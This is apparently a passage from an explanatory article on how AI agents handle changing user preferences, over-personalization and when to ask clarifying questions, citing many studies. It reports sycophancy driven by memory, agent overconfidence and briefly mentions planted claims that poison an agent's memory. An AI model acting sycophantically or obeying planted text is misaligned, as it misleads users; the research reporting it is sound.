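Asking is easier for the agent than inferring the new preference, because it only has to suspect that something may have changed. But most events in a user's life won't have changed anything relevant, so many questions would be unnecessary, and some, such as one prompted by a divorce, may be unwelcome. Whether to ask therefore also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

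### Real changes and corrupted memories

Sometimes the agent sees a direct statement that a preference has changed, and has to decide whether to believe it. Hossain and colleagues imagine an agent that has recorded a user's liking for detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, it reads a sentence saying that the user wants short summaries without code. From the sentence alone, the agent can't tell whether the user has moved into management, wants brevity only in certain meetings, or was being sarcastic after a long answer. It also can't tell whether somebody else planted the sentence in a document to change how the agent behaves.

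An agent's memory can also become inaccurate without anyone tampering with it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model that repeatedly summarizes its own notes can make a mild preference sound slightly stronger each time, until the agent acts against what the user wants. "Usually takes the cheaper flight" might become "prefers cheap flights" and then "insists on the lowest fare". An agent that reads only the last version can't tell that the traveller never insisted on the lowest fare.

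Two clues are easy for an agent to check: how long ago something last confirmed the old preference, and which channel the new claim came through, such as the user's own message or a shared document. CAPTURE's theorem sets a limit on how well any rule can do with only these clues. Let F be the share of false claims that the rule accepts and R the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Then

F + R ≥ 1 − δ,

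where δ measures how differently the clues are distributed in the two cases. It is 0 if genuine and false claims look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. With δ at 0, the agent can accept everything, reject everything or toss a coin, and the two error rates will still add up to at least 1.

In a matched sample of simulated cases, the researchers estimated δ at about 0.34, so the rates of accepting false claims and rejecting genuine changes of mind had to add up to at least 66%. A filter that trusted only the user's own channel accepted 21% of the false claims and rejected 46% of the genuine changes. Those rates add up to 67%, so by that estimate the filter did about as well as such a rule can.

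#### What asking adds

The theorem has two further parts. Reading the whole history can lower the error and never raises the lowest error achievable, at least against an adversary who doesn't adapt. Asking can go further, because it brings in new information instead of reinterpreting the old. Suppose that e is the error rate of the best rule that never asks, ε is the chance that the user's answer misleads the agent, and κ is the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. Always asking then beats every rule that never asks if

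κ + ε < e.

If genuine and false claims are equally common, the matched sample gives an e of about 0.33 for rules that use only the two clues. If asking a question is a tenth as bad as making a mistake and 5% of answers are misleading, the left side is 0.15, well below 0.33, so asking is better. An agent that learned more from the history would have a lower e and gain less from asking.

The theorem assumes that answers are wrong at a fixed rate and that nobody can tamper with them. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is nearly circular, because they define a genuine change partly by what the user confirms. The result therefore shows when a question would help, but not how accurately real people answer.

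In simulated tests, CAPTURE asked a question in about 8% of interactions. It followed 83.5% of genuine changes in preference and wrongly adopted 8.9% of remarks that weren't real changes, such as sarcasm. A memory that favoured the newest information followed slightly more genuine changes (85.7%) but adopted 41.2% of the other remarks. When CAPTURE was tested without questions, it followed 3.6 percentage points fewer genuine changes. On HorizonBench, where it couldn't ask, it revised outdated beliefs correctly 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the memory that favoured new information. CAPTURE's protection against planted claims was much weaker when the adversary knew how the system worked.

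### Preferences that hold but don't belong

Over-personalization can happen when every stored fact is true and current. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built a test of 1,700 questions from the long conversation histories of 20 users. They distinguish three types:

- **Irrelevance.** The agent brings up personal facts that have nothing to do with the question. A software engineer who asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew probably doesn't want a coding lesson.
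- **Sycophancy.** The agent agrees with the user because of what it remembers about them. In one test, an engineer at an electric car company suggests that everyone should switch at once because electric cars never cause any emissions.
- **Repetition.** The agent gives nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps returning to the same memory.

Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. One system retrieves the past messages most similar to the question. The other three, Mem0, MemU and MemOS, extract and organize facts about the user. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning less over-personalization.

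| Model | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 56 | 46 | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 52 | 37 | 33 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76 | 49 | 41 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81 | 48 | 35 | 34 | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73 | 48 | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 37 |

Memory lowered the score by 26% to 61%, and the more elaborate memory systems did worse than simple retrieval with every model. One reason is that the systems fetched memories even when the question had nothing to do with the user. The models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention per word as they gave the question.

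The table overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use. Human reviewers kept a question only if the answer written with memory seemed inappropriate compared with the one written without it. The researchers also told the models to act as the user's friend and to include personal information where relevant. A system with no memory scores high because it has almost nothing to over-personalize with.

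#### Attempts to fix it

Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing memories before the model answered. For GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, the most effective was showing the model worked examples of discarding irrelevant memories, which raised the score from 46 to 66. The score rose from 48 to 89 on questions about unrelated subjects, but only from 22 to 27 when users asked the agent to confirm things they had never told it. The fixes that reduced over-personalization most also tended to make agents worse at recalling what users had told them, by up to 8.5 points on a separate test.

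Tests with newer models showed the same trade-off. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions chosen because they tended to provoke mistakes. In the median model, a memory from one area of the user's life distorted an answer about another in 53% of cases. In 97% of the cases that called for objectivity, the median model's answer favoured the user's stored beliefs.

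In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) then tested two remedies on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sorting memories under headings such as health and finance reduced the distorted answers by about 9 percentage points on average, but barely reduced sycophancy, from 96.5% to around 95%. Retrieving only memories that closely resembled the question reduced distorted answers from 56% to 24%, but the models then failed to properly use a helpful memory 71% of the time, up from 23%.

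Over-personalization may do more harm when an agent acts, because the user often doesn't see the details. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models work tasks along with memories about the user's private life. In one task, the user habitually skimmed novels, which might lead the agent to choose a "quick" check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. Other memories described people who, like the traveller, always buy the cheapest option. Depending on the model, such memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

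These are worst-case figures, since the researchers refined each task to produce as much of this effect as possible. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 50% to 33%, still far above its 7% with neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues also found that memory systems often store a remark without its context, so a comment about cheap holidays can become a general rule about money. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

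It's hard to filter memories by relevance because a relevant memory may not share the request's subject. For the trip to Lisbon, the most important memory may be a wedding invitation that doesn't mention flights. In one of Dabas and colleagues' harder cases, the agent has to plan meals for a user who follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics. That memory doesn't mention food, but it implies that the user is vegetarian. Across 50 such cases, a filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes replacing fixed rules with models trained on users' own judgments of when an answer made good use of a memory.

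### Why more history may not help

It is tempting to deal with both failures by giving the agent more of the record. The earlier calculation shows how little that can achieve for a lapsed preference. Suppose the agent had so many old bookings that it was completely certain what the traveller wanted a year ago. The chance that the cheapest fare is right today would then be

0.694 × 1 + 0.306 × 0.5 ≈ 0.85.

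So even unlimited evidence from before the last booking could raise the agent's confidence only from 78% to 85%. The remaining doubt is about what has happened since that booking, and older bookings contain no information about it.

The limit is stricter when a past preference may not apply to the present request. Suppose the traveller has never flown to a wedding. They may always want the cheapest fare, or they may want it unless they have to arrive on time. As with the €100 limit, both explanations fit every past booking, so more bookings of the same kind can't decide between them. Those bookings do make the agent surer about ordinary trips, but unless it treats the wedding as a separate question, it will also become surer about the wedding with no new evidence.

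A longer record can make a model less accurate. When Lu and colleagues gave one model a user's whole history, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 64% to 52%. A second model's accuracy rose from 37% to 53%, so the effect depends on the model.

More history helps if it contains a similar situation, such as an earlier wedding for which the traveller paid extra to avoid a connection. Newer messages can reveal that the situation has changed. If neither shows what the traveller wants now, the agent has to rely on general knowledge of how people react to such events. The annotators in Li and colleagues' study did this successfully, but the answers they were matching came from a language model's scenario rather than a real person's choices. A real traveller with a new baby may want the nonstop flight to make the trip easier, or may care more about getting the €90 fare because the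 baby has added to their expenses.

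## Deciding whether to ask or act

On the assumptions used so far, there is a 78% chance that the cheapest fare is right for the trip to Lisbon. A 22% chance of error is fine for some decisions and much too high for others, so the agent also has to consider how bad a mistake would be and how much a question would bother the traveller.

### The rule

Suppose that fixing a wrong ticket would cost the traveller €120 in fees and higher fares, and that answering a question takes €2 worth of their attention. If the agent buys the cheapest ticket now, the expected loss is 0.22 × €120 = €26.40. If it asks and the traveller answers accurately, it buys the right ticket and the only loss is the €2 worth of attention, so it should ask.

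Now suppose the airline lets passengers switch flights for €5. The agent is just as unsure as before, but the expected loss from acting is now 0.22 × €5 = €1.10. This is less than €2, so the agent should buy the ticket without asking.

The general rule comes from decision theory and dates from the 1960s. The best the agent can expect from acting now is

V(b) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> b(θ) U(θ, a),

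where θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives it, a is an action, and U(θ, a) is how good that action is for a user who wants θ. The *value of information* of a question q is the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer first:

VoI(q) = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) V(b<sub>y</sub>) − V(b).

Here y is a possible answer, P(y) is how likely the agent thinks that answer is, and b<sub>y</sub> is what the agent would believe after hearing it. If asking reduces utility by c, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

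Suppose either wrong ticket costs €120 to fix. Buying the one-stop ticket then loses 0.22 × €120 = €26.40 on average, and buying the nonstop loses 0.78 × €120 = €93.60, so V(b) is −€26.40. After an accurate answer the agent loses nothing, so the question is worth €26.40, or €24.40 after subtracting the €2 it costs the traveller.

For a question that settles the matter, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is more than c divided by the cost of a mistake. The confidence it needs before acting therefore depends on the stakes:

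| Cost of fixing a wrong ticket | Expected loss from acting at 78% | Confidence needed to act without asking |
|---|---|---|
| €120 | €26.40 | 98.3% |
| €20 | €4.40 | 90% |
| €5 | €1.10 | 60% |

Most questions resolve less uncertainty than asking about the flights directly. Suppose the agent asks whether the traveller has to be somewhere soon after landing, and expects a yes 20% of the time. A yes would lower the chance that the cheapest fare is right to 30%, and a no would raise it to 90%. The agent would buy the nonstop after a yes, with an expected loss of €36, and the one-stop after a no, with an expected loss of €12. The average is 0.2 × €36 + 0.8 × €12 = €16.80, compared with €26.40 without asking, so the question is worth €9.60. It's worth asking if the agent can't ask about the flights directly.

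The €2 should include the cost of delay, since the €90 fare may be gone if the traveller takes a day to reply. The calculation also assumes that the traveller answers accurately. Hossain and colleagues' condition for lapsed preferences is the same rule with an allowance for misleading answers.

### Estimating the terms with a language model

Nobody hands the agent these probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get them by prompting a language model. Their method works as follows:

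1. The model reads the request and the user's history and gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For flights, it estimates for each feature, such as price, whether the user prefers lower values, prefers higher ones or doesn't care.
2. It proposes questions with a short list of possible answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely the user is to give each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the history, estimates the probabilities again and finds the action that would then be best.
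5. The program averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it. Otherwise it acts.

After a real answer, the agent goes through the steps again.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, REVOIR, which doesn't need a fixed list of things the user might want. For ambiguous questions, a model writes five guesses at what the user means, in ordinary sentences, and weights each guess by scoring from 0 to 10 how well it fits the conversation. The model then proposes five clarifying questions and simulates how a user with each intention would answer. For each simulated answer, it works out what the assistant would do next and scores the result against the guesses.

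REVOIR also allows for the user correcting the agent after it acts. It asks only if V<sub>ask</sub> is greater than V<sub>act</sub>, where

V<sub>ask</sub> = expected reward after the answer − cost of the question and answer,

V<sub>act</sub> = expected reward from acting now + expected reward from a second attempt after a correction − cost of the correction.

When no correction is possible, the last two terms of V<sub>act</sub> are zero. For example, if the agent immediately pays for a non-refundable ticket, a correction comes too late to help. But if it can put the ticket in a basket and let the traveller object before paying, acting provides much the same information as asking. (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole reward after the answer, while Dong and colleagues use it for the improvement over acting now. Both definitions give the same comparison between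 asking and acting.)

Both methods look only one question ahead, which can make them stop asking too soon. The start time of a wedding may not settle which flight to buy until the agent also knows how far the venue is from the airport. An agent that considers each question separately could value both questions at zero.

### How well these methods work

#### Flights, shopping and diagnosis

Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a mixed game of 20 Questions, the agent had to guess one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In a shopping task, they removed details from requests, so "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". They compared the method with four others: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the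 model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

The flight task is the closest to the traveller's case. The agent saw five earlier rounds in which a user had picked a flight from several options, then had to pick one of three new flights for the same user. Each flight had eight features, and a hidden scoring rule for each user determined how good the agent's pick was. These are the results for GPT-4.1 when each question cost 0.01:

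| Method | Score of chosen flight | Questions | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 0.24 | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| Always ask four questions | 0.36 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Value of information | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

One or two well-chosen questions doubled the score the agent got from past choices alone. Those choices were better evidence than an agent would usually find in an inbox, because the agent could see the flights each user had turned down.

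When each question carried a penalty of 0.05, the same model asked 0.8 questions on average and finished with 0.25, still ahead of the other methods. But it would have finished with 0.28 if it had behaved as though the penalty were 0.01, so it seems to have underestimated the value of asking.

By the paper's count, value of information matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each setting. That count is slightly generous, since with GPT-4.1 in the shopping task, for instance, asking no questions did a little better at the higher cost (0.54 against 0.52). The clear losses came in 20 Questions with Gemini at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20 per question, the agent kept asking and scored −0.96, when it would have scored 0 by asking no questions.

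The diagnosis example shows why stakes matter. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent asked four more questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped first, at question 8, and correctly guessed an alpaca with only 55% confidence. The threshold agent continued to question 17 and gave the same answer.

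#### Household planning

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household robot that makes breakfast for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. A language model played each person. The table gives the results for people whose preferences had not appeared in any training data or examples. All figures except REVOIR's come from the benchmark's original paper.

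| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

For people whose profiles were among its examples, REVOIR reached 58.8%, against 44.1% for the agent trained to ask.

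Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as the agent that always asked, with a tenth of the questions. Its lead with examples came partly from reading other people's preference profiles, which helped it guess what this person might care about. Even an agent that knew every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, so many of the remaining failures come from the cooking plan and can't be fixed by asking questions.

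#### Ambiguous questions and corrections

REVOIR's other test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, whose 1947 and 1994 versions cast different actors in the role. A language model again played the user. With a small Llama model and a tight limit on words, REVOIR asked an average of 1.9 questions when its first answer was final and 1.0 when the user could correct it. The other methods showed no similar drop.

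A method that generated 20 responses at each step and picked one of the best scored slightly higher than REVOIR on final answers (0.56 against 0.55), but it used more than three times as much text. REVOIR itself used four to eight times as much text as a standard agent, which seems acceptable before a €150 purchase but not before every search.

### What models do without such a rule

Reasoning for longer may not help a model notice when it needs to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using a standard method that alternates written reasoning with actions. Above the "low" setting, the model asked for very little clarification, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve an answer to their first interpretation,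 rather than to check whether another question would help. The models tested were small, so the finding may not apply to the largest ones now on sale.

Models may also fail to ask even when they can recognise that they should. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which a user's earlier preference has become doubtful. For example, someone who has said they like savoury food mentions exploring the local bakeries. When people chose between different replies, they picked one that simply acted on the old preference in only 8.5% of these cases. But acting on it was the main strategy in 59% of the replies that eight models wrote.

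When the models had four replies to choose from, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time in the uncertain cases. When they had to write their own, only 37% were suitable. They carried out the right strategy 95% of the time when the researchers told them which one to use, so the weak point is choosing to ask. Dey and colleagues tried five kinds of prompting, such as defining the strategies and giving examples, and none helped consistently. Training the models on people's preferred strategies helped somewhat.

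#### Asking too late

An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents tasks with missing information and supplied it at different points. They argue that because an agent can't undo what it has already done, the value of an answer is at most its value at the start multiplied by the share of the work that didn't depend on the missing information.

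The researchers left the goal out of one set of tasks. Agents that never received it succeeded at least once in three tries on 40% of these tasks, compared with 80% for agents that had it from the start. The figure was 78% when agents received the goal a tenth of the way through, but only 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, were less urgent, and learning them halfway through still helped a little. When models could decide for themselves whether to ask on similar tasks, those that did asked their first question about halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

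For the Lisbon trip, the agent should ask about stops before it books a hotel and an airport transfer to match the one-stop flight's arrival. Once those are booked, a wrong flight would cost more than €120 to fix.

### Other ways to decide

#### Always asking

An agent that always asks never fails to ask when it should. Always asking is the right policy for the flight when a wrong ticket costs €120. When a wrong ticket costs €5, it wastes €0.90 per booking, which hardly matters for one question. But a trip involves dozens of choices, and most people would rather cook breakfast themselves than answer 22 questions about it. In Dong and colleagues' tests, asking more questions usually improved the result at first, but beyond some point, which differed between tasks, the burden of extra questions outweighed their benefit.

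#### Confidence thresholds

A designer could instead tell the agent to ask whenever it is less than 90% confident. With a 78% chance of being right, it would ask about the Lisbon flight in both versions of the example, though in the €5 version it shouldn't. If it were 95% confident and a mistake cost €120, it would buy the ticket without asking, even though the expected loss is €6 and a question costs the traveller only €2.

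A threshold can work well if somebody sets it correctly for each kind of decision. In 20 Questions with Gemini, the best threshold was 90% when each question carried a small penalty and 50% when it carried a large one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tuned a similar threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how far an agent should narrow down the user's meaning before answering. For one Llama model, the best value was 0.25 when answers were final and 0.85 when users could correct them. A personal assistant that books flights, answers messages and buys chargers would need many such thresholds.

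#### Questions chosen to reduce uncertainty

An agent can also choose the question that is expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. Researchers call this reduction *information gain*. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this approach to agents that use software tools, scoring each question by how far the question and its answer shift the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal. This discourages the vague, safe questions that models otherwise tend to ask.

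But an agent can learn a lot from an answer without changing its decision. Suppose a yes to the question about having to be somewhere soon after landing would lower the chance that the cheapest fare is right only to 60%, while a no would raise it to 82.5%. The agent would buy the one-stop flight either way, and its expected loss would still average €26.40, so the question has some information gain but zero value.

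Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of REVOIR that optimised for information gain but still penalised messages. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version and the threshold method came close to REVOIR's accuracy when answers were final, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Information gain seems most useful for choosing between questions about the same decision, but it is a poor guide to when the agent should stop asking.

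#### Separate scores for the request and the action

A single confidence score combines two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure which flight the traveller wants, or whether it can complete an awkward booking form. Asking the traveller can resolve only the first kind.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its action. Before choosing an action, the model rates the uncertainty of the request as 0 if there is only one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. It then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If the uncertainty score is 0.5 or more, the model must ask the user for clarification.

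Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which had missing details. He measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of incomplete requests the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were justified. Averaged over five models, separate scores gave an F1 of 0.68 on the household tasks, a single confidence score gave 0.39, and a single score that the agent could look back on at later steps gave 0.50. On the shopping tasks, the figures were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, in the same order.

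Results vary widely around the averages. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about half of the incomplete household requests but only about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the household figure from 48% to 4%. The extra instructions may also distract the model from the task. On simulated websites where no details were missing, GPT-5.1 completed 32% of the tasks with a single score and 19% with separate scores, though the average drop across all models and tasks was under two percentage points.

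Separate scores also leave out the stakes, so an agent might ask about the colour of a €3 phone cable as readily as the destination of a flight. The score for the request would work better as an input to the value-of-information rule, which depends on how likely the agent is to have misunderstood the user and how serious the consequences would be.

### Agents that are too sure to ask

The rule can lead to the wrong decision if the agent's probability estimate is wrong. Suppose the true chance that the cheapest fare is right is still 78%, but the agent estimates it at 99%. It computes an expected loss of 0.01 × €120 = €1.20, which is less than the €2 cost of asking, so it buys the ticket. The true expected loss is €26.40. Over 100 such bookings, the agent would buy about 22 wrong tickets, at a cost of €2,640, to avoid questions that would have cost €200.

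Smaller errors would do no harm here. With €120 at stake, the agent asks whenever its confidence is below 98.3%, so it still makes the right decision if it estimates 90% instead of 78%. This may be why Dong and colleagues' method did well on medical diagnosis even though the models' probabilities were less reliable there. Underconfidence also does little harm, since an unnecessary question wastes at most €2.

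Unfortunately, extreme overconfidence does occur. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would solve, or had solved, each of 100 programming tasks. After reviewing the finished work, the agents gave these average estimates:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
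|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before the work began, Gemini put the chance of success at 99% on average. Consulting other models wouldn't have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

Fixing code differs from guessing what someone wants, and newer models may judge themselves better. But Matsnev's agents were also overconfident on shopping and household tasks, with all three ways of reporting confidence. Wrong guesses about preferences can also be harder to detect than faulty code, because a programmer can run the tests, while a traveller who would have liked the nonstop may never say so.

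### Remedies for overconfidence

#### Learning from past errors

One remedy is *calibration*, or matching the agent's stated confidence to how often it is right. If the agent has said "99%" about many bookings and only 78% of them turned out to be right, the designer can program the system to treat 99% as 78%. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a correction of this kind reduced the average gap between GPT's stated confidence and its results from 0.42 to 0.01.

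The correction doesn't show which of the agent's guesses are wrong. GPT's original estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures, and rescaling them doesn't change their order. A travel agent that always reports 99% confidence would always report 78% after correction. It would then ask about every booking with €120 at stake and none with €5 at stake. That is a big improvement, but the agent would still ask a traveller whose wishes were obvious.

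Asking the agent to look for its own mistakes may help with this. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to find bugs before giving an estimate, the average gap fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Gemini and Claude also lowered their estimates more for work that had failed than for work that had succeeded, though with 100 tasks this could be chance. GPT lowered both about equally. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work also helped, but less. For the flight, the agent could list reasons this traveller might want the nonstop before it states a probability.

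Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating confidence that matches the outcome. The agent's confidence became a usable early warning of failure, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

All these corrections need outcomes to learn from. If the traveller checked ten bookings and reported every wrong one, an agent that was right 78% of the time would have a 92% chance of at least one error, compared with about 10% for an agent that really was right 99% of the time. But one person may take years to make ten bookings, so companies would have to pool results from many users. They would also have to look for unreported errors, or the measured error rate would be too low. *An Analysis of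 Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may carry over poorly to specialized subjects and that a model update can change it. A correction fitted to restaurant bookings last spring may therefore not suit flights today.

#### A minimum error rate

A cruder remedy is to make the agent assume at least, say, a 5% chance that it is wrong, however sure it is. The expected loss on the Lisbon flight is then at least 0.05 × €120 = €6, so the agent asks even when its estimated confidence is 99%. When a mistake costs €5, the minimum expected loss is only €0.25, which is too low to make the agent ask.

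Such a minimum works as a spending limit. If a question costs €2 and the minimum is 5%, the agent asks whenever a mistake would cost more than €2 / 0.05 = €40. If the agent's 99% confidence in the Lisbon booking was justified, asking loses the traveller only €0.80, the difference between the €2 question and the €1.20 risk. If it was not, asking protects the traveller from losing €24.40.

The minimum error rate can still fail to protect users when a mistake costs less than €40. If a mistake costs €30, an agent that reports 99% confidence uses the 5% minimum and calculates an expected loss of €1.50, so it acts. If its true error rate is 22%, the expected loss is €6.60. Designers should therefore base the minimum on measured errors where they have them, and set it somewhat higher where they don't.

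#### Compulsory confirmation for irreversible acts

Under the third remedy, the agent must get the user's confirmation before doing anything it can't undo, however confident it is. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes. The lowest, R0, covers actions that only read, and R1 covers changes that the agent can reverse exactly. R2 covers changes it can reverse except for a small difference that the user accepts. The highest, R4, includes sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make people forget it. Any action the system doesn't recognize also goes into R4. By default, the system requires approval for actions in R2 and above.

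An agent can exactly reverse an action only if somebody saved the earlier state, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Buying a plane ticket fails the second condition if the airline has to agree to a refund, and it probably fails the third as well. Waghmare and Sufi add that a refund doesn't necessarily make up for all the consequences.

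The researchers replayed 1,209 ordinary recorded tasks and found that their system would have stopped for approval about 1.6 times per task. That is bearable for booking a flight but could be annoying for small errands. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have stopped almost as often, so the finer classes didn't reduce interruptions. The classes are also uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the system's draft ratings with AI help, only 75 matched and 67 of the new ratings were higher, which suggests that the drafts often underestimated how hard actions were to undo.

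Even so, this is the strongest of the three remedies when a mistake would be permanent, because it works even if the agent's confidence is meaningless. It also seems to fit what users want. The students Pochampally and colleagues studied most wanted the agent to ask before it emailed a professor.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions isn't enough on its own, because reversible mistakes can also waste a lot of time. An agent that spends an evening planning a week in Lisbon around the wrong flight has done nothing permanent until it pays, but the traveller may have to start again. Before that kind of work, the agent still has to weigh the interruption of asking against the likely harm of a mistake, using either a corrected error rate or a minimum one. When it reaches the payment page, it should stop for approval even if it puts its confidence at 99%.

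## Asking for confirmation and recording its scope

Before it pays, the agent asks the traveller to confirm the purchase. The wording of the question affects which mistakes the traveller can correct and how likely they are to notice one. The agent then has to decide whether a yes covers only this ticket, the hotel as well, or every cheap ticket from now on.

### Five ways to ask

| Form | Wording for the Lisbon flight | What the answer can correct | What it can miss |
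|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Almost anything, including needs the agent never considered | Whatever the traveller doesn't think to mention |
| Choice between goals | "One stop for €90 or nonstop for €150?" | A wrong guess about money and time | Options the agent left out |
| Inferred goal with its evidence | "Your last seven flights were the cheapest on offer, so I'm looking for the cheapest again. Is that right for this trip?" | The guess and the reasoning behind it | Doubts the traveller doesn't bother to raise |
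| Preview of a plan | "I'll book the €90 flight, which lands at 16:40 after a three-hour stop, then a transfer and two hotel nights. Any changes?" | Consequences the traveller hadn't foreseen | Details in a long plan that the traveller skims |
| Approval of a finished action | "The €90 one-stop ticket is ready to buy and is non-refundable. Pay now?" | A wrong name, date or price | A wrong goal, if other bookings already depend on it |

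Open questions and choices between goals are clarifying questions. The other forms ask the traveller to confirm something the agent has already worked out.

An open question works best when the agent can't list the likely answers, but people leave out what they take for granted. The traveller in Ellis and Huang's example, who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington and got a very long layover, would probably not have mentioned layovers in reply to "What matters to you?" either. A choice between two fares is quicker to answer and reminds the traveller of the trade-off. But if they would rather leave a day earlier, neither fare helps. Adding "something else" as a third option partly solves this with almost no extra effort.

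When the agent gives its evidence, the traveller can reply "I was a student then". The agent then learns that the seven bookings reflected a tight budget, which should change its guesses about later trips too. It would have learned much less from seeing the traveller pick the €150 flight. But a question that cites past bookings also suggests its own answer. Some evidence is better left unmentioned. If the traveller's searches hint at a pregnancy, the agent can offer both fares without explaining why it doubts the usual one.

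A preview is useful because people don't always foresee what their goals lead to. A traveller who asked for the cheapest flight may not have realised it would land at 16:40. Seeing the time reminds them that the wedding starts two hours later and that a missed connection could make them miss it. But a single yes to a preview covers several decisions, and the traveller may have checked the flight and ignored the hotel.

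Asking for approval at the payment page lets the user catch mistakes in the details. By then the agent may have chosen a hotel and a transfer to match the flight, so changing the goal would mean redoing those choices. If the agent waits until after paying to ask, an objection can improve only the next booking. For a sizeable purchase, it seems best to offer the choice early, so the user can correct the goal, and to ask for approval at the end, so they can correct the details.

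### How much a yes is worth

Suppose the agent is 78% sure that the traveller wants the cheapest fare, and asks "Book the cheapest, as usual?" Nearly everyone who wants the cheapest fare will say yes. So will some people who don't, because they are busy, trust the agent or don't realize that there is a nonstop. For illustration, assume that 98% of those who want the cheapest fare say yes and that 40% of the others do too. Then

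P(wants cheapest | yes) = (0.78 × 0.98) / (0.78 × 0.98 + 0.22 × 0.40) = 0.764 / 0.852 ≈ 0.90.

The agent could instead show the two fares and ask which one the traveller wants. Assume that people pick the wrong one 5% of the time, whichever they prefer. If the traveller picks the cheapest,

P(wants cheapest | picks cheapest) = (0.78 × 0.95) / (0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.05) = 0.741 / 0.752 ≈ 0.985.

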